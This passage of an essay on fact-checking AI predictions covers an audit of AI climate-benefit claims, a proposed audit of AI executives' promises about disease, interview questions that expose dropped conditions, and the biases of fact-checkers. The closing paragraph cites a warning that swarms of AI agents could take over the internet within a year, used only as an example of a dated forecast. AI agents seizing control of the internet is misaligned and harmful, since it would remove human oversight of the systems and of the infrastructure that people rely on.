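An audit goes further than a checklist because it examines many claims by the same method and counts the results. *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), a report by the energy analyst Ketan Joshi for a group of environmental organisations, audits 154 claims about AI's climate benefits made by technology companies and the International Energy Agency. Joshi checked what evidence each claim cited. Only 26 per cent cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing. He also sorted the claims by type of AI and found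 that most of the benefits came from older, specialised machine learning, while the energy-intensive chatbots that the companies were building data centres for contributed little.

Joshi's sponsors campaign against fossil fuels, and the report's title makes his view clear. His method is still good, because anyone can repeat the count. A claim without a citation may still be true, but readers have no way to check it. His finding about types of AI resembles Javorsky's complaint that the success of specialised tools in medicine makes promises about superintelligence more believable.

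Nobody seems to have done the same for disease and poverty. An auditor could collect every public statement on those subjects by the heads of the ten largest AI companies in one year, and record for each whether it had a condition, whether the condition was in the same sentence as the claim, what evidence the speaker cited and whether there was a deadline. Two people should code each statement separately, because conditions such as "if we do this right" are very ambiguous, and Nieminen and Sankari mention earlier research in which fact-checkers agreed well about obvious truths and falsehoods but less well about ambiguous statements. The audit would show whether Amodei is typical, since he is now the main example largely because he has written so much.

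### Questions for interviewers

An interviewer, unlike the reader of an essay or a post, can ask follow-up questions. These four would make a speaker choose between the conditional and the unconditional claim.

1. "If AI turns out not to be safe, do you still expect these cures?"
2. "How likely do you think it is that it will be safe?"
3. "Would you be happy if we reported only the version with the 'if'?"
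4. "What would have to happen by 2030 for you to say that you were wrong?"

Anyone who answers yes to the opening question believes the benefits do not depend on safety, and should defend that view as Barnett does. If they answer no, they have publicly accepted the condition, and the interviewer can quote that answer the next time they leave it out. Asking for a probability matters because an optimist and a pessimist can both sincerely accept the conditional claim.

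A speaker can say yes to the third question without meaning it, but the newspaper then has permission to print the condition in its headline, and the speaker has little reason to complain. The last question is the hardest to dodge. Someone who has predicted that AI might help can reasonably reply that it's too early to say, but that reply is strange from someone who has just given a deadline.

Interviewers should also ask about conditions other than safety, because a speaker with a well-rehearsed safety answer may never have had to explain who will run the trials.

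### Where checking can go wrong

A critic who demands an "if" in every sentence will be tiresome and often wrong. PolitiFact makes allowances for hyperbole in speeches and avoids minor "gotchas". A researcher who tells a school class that AI will cure diseases has not misled anyone in a way that matters. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) describes a model for selecting claims by the harm they are likely to do, both immediately and as they accumulate. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying it out since 2024. A dropped condition deserves attention when people are about to vote, invest or put off treatment because of it, but little when the condition is almost certain to hold.

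Fact-checkers also spread the claims they check. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to find a statement more believable if they have seen or heard it before, even without a reason to believe it. Many of the doctors who attacked the ten-year prediction quoted NIK's caption, so their followers saw the unconditional version again, this time from a doctor. *The Debunking Handbook* (2020), a guide by a large group of researchers, advises writers to begin with the facts, state the false claim once with a warning, and return to the facts. A writer reporting a prediction can begin with what it depends on: "Drugs usually take seven or eight years to get through trials and approval. Amodei thinks AI will end cancer in less than ten."

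The remaining danger is bias in choosing whom to check. Someone who fears AI will notice a missing "if" more readily in a promise than in a warning, and an enthusiast will do the opposite. FactCheck.org tries to limit this bias in politics by spending equal time reviewing what Republicans and Democrats say in the same kinds of places. It does not aim for equal numbers of critical articles, which would be a mistake if one side made more false claims. It also drops statements that prove accurate, so readers cannot use its articles to judge which side is more honest. A newsroom could likewise spend as many hours checking warnings about AI as checking promises, and publish whatever it finds.

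Amodei is an easy place to start because he forecasts both benefits and dangers. In September 2026 he warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Like his forecast about disease, the warning has a deadline, and it depends on what companies do in the meantime. Its deadline is September 2027, nine years before the one for cancer, so anyone who has recorded the later date should record the earlier one too.
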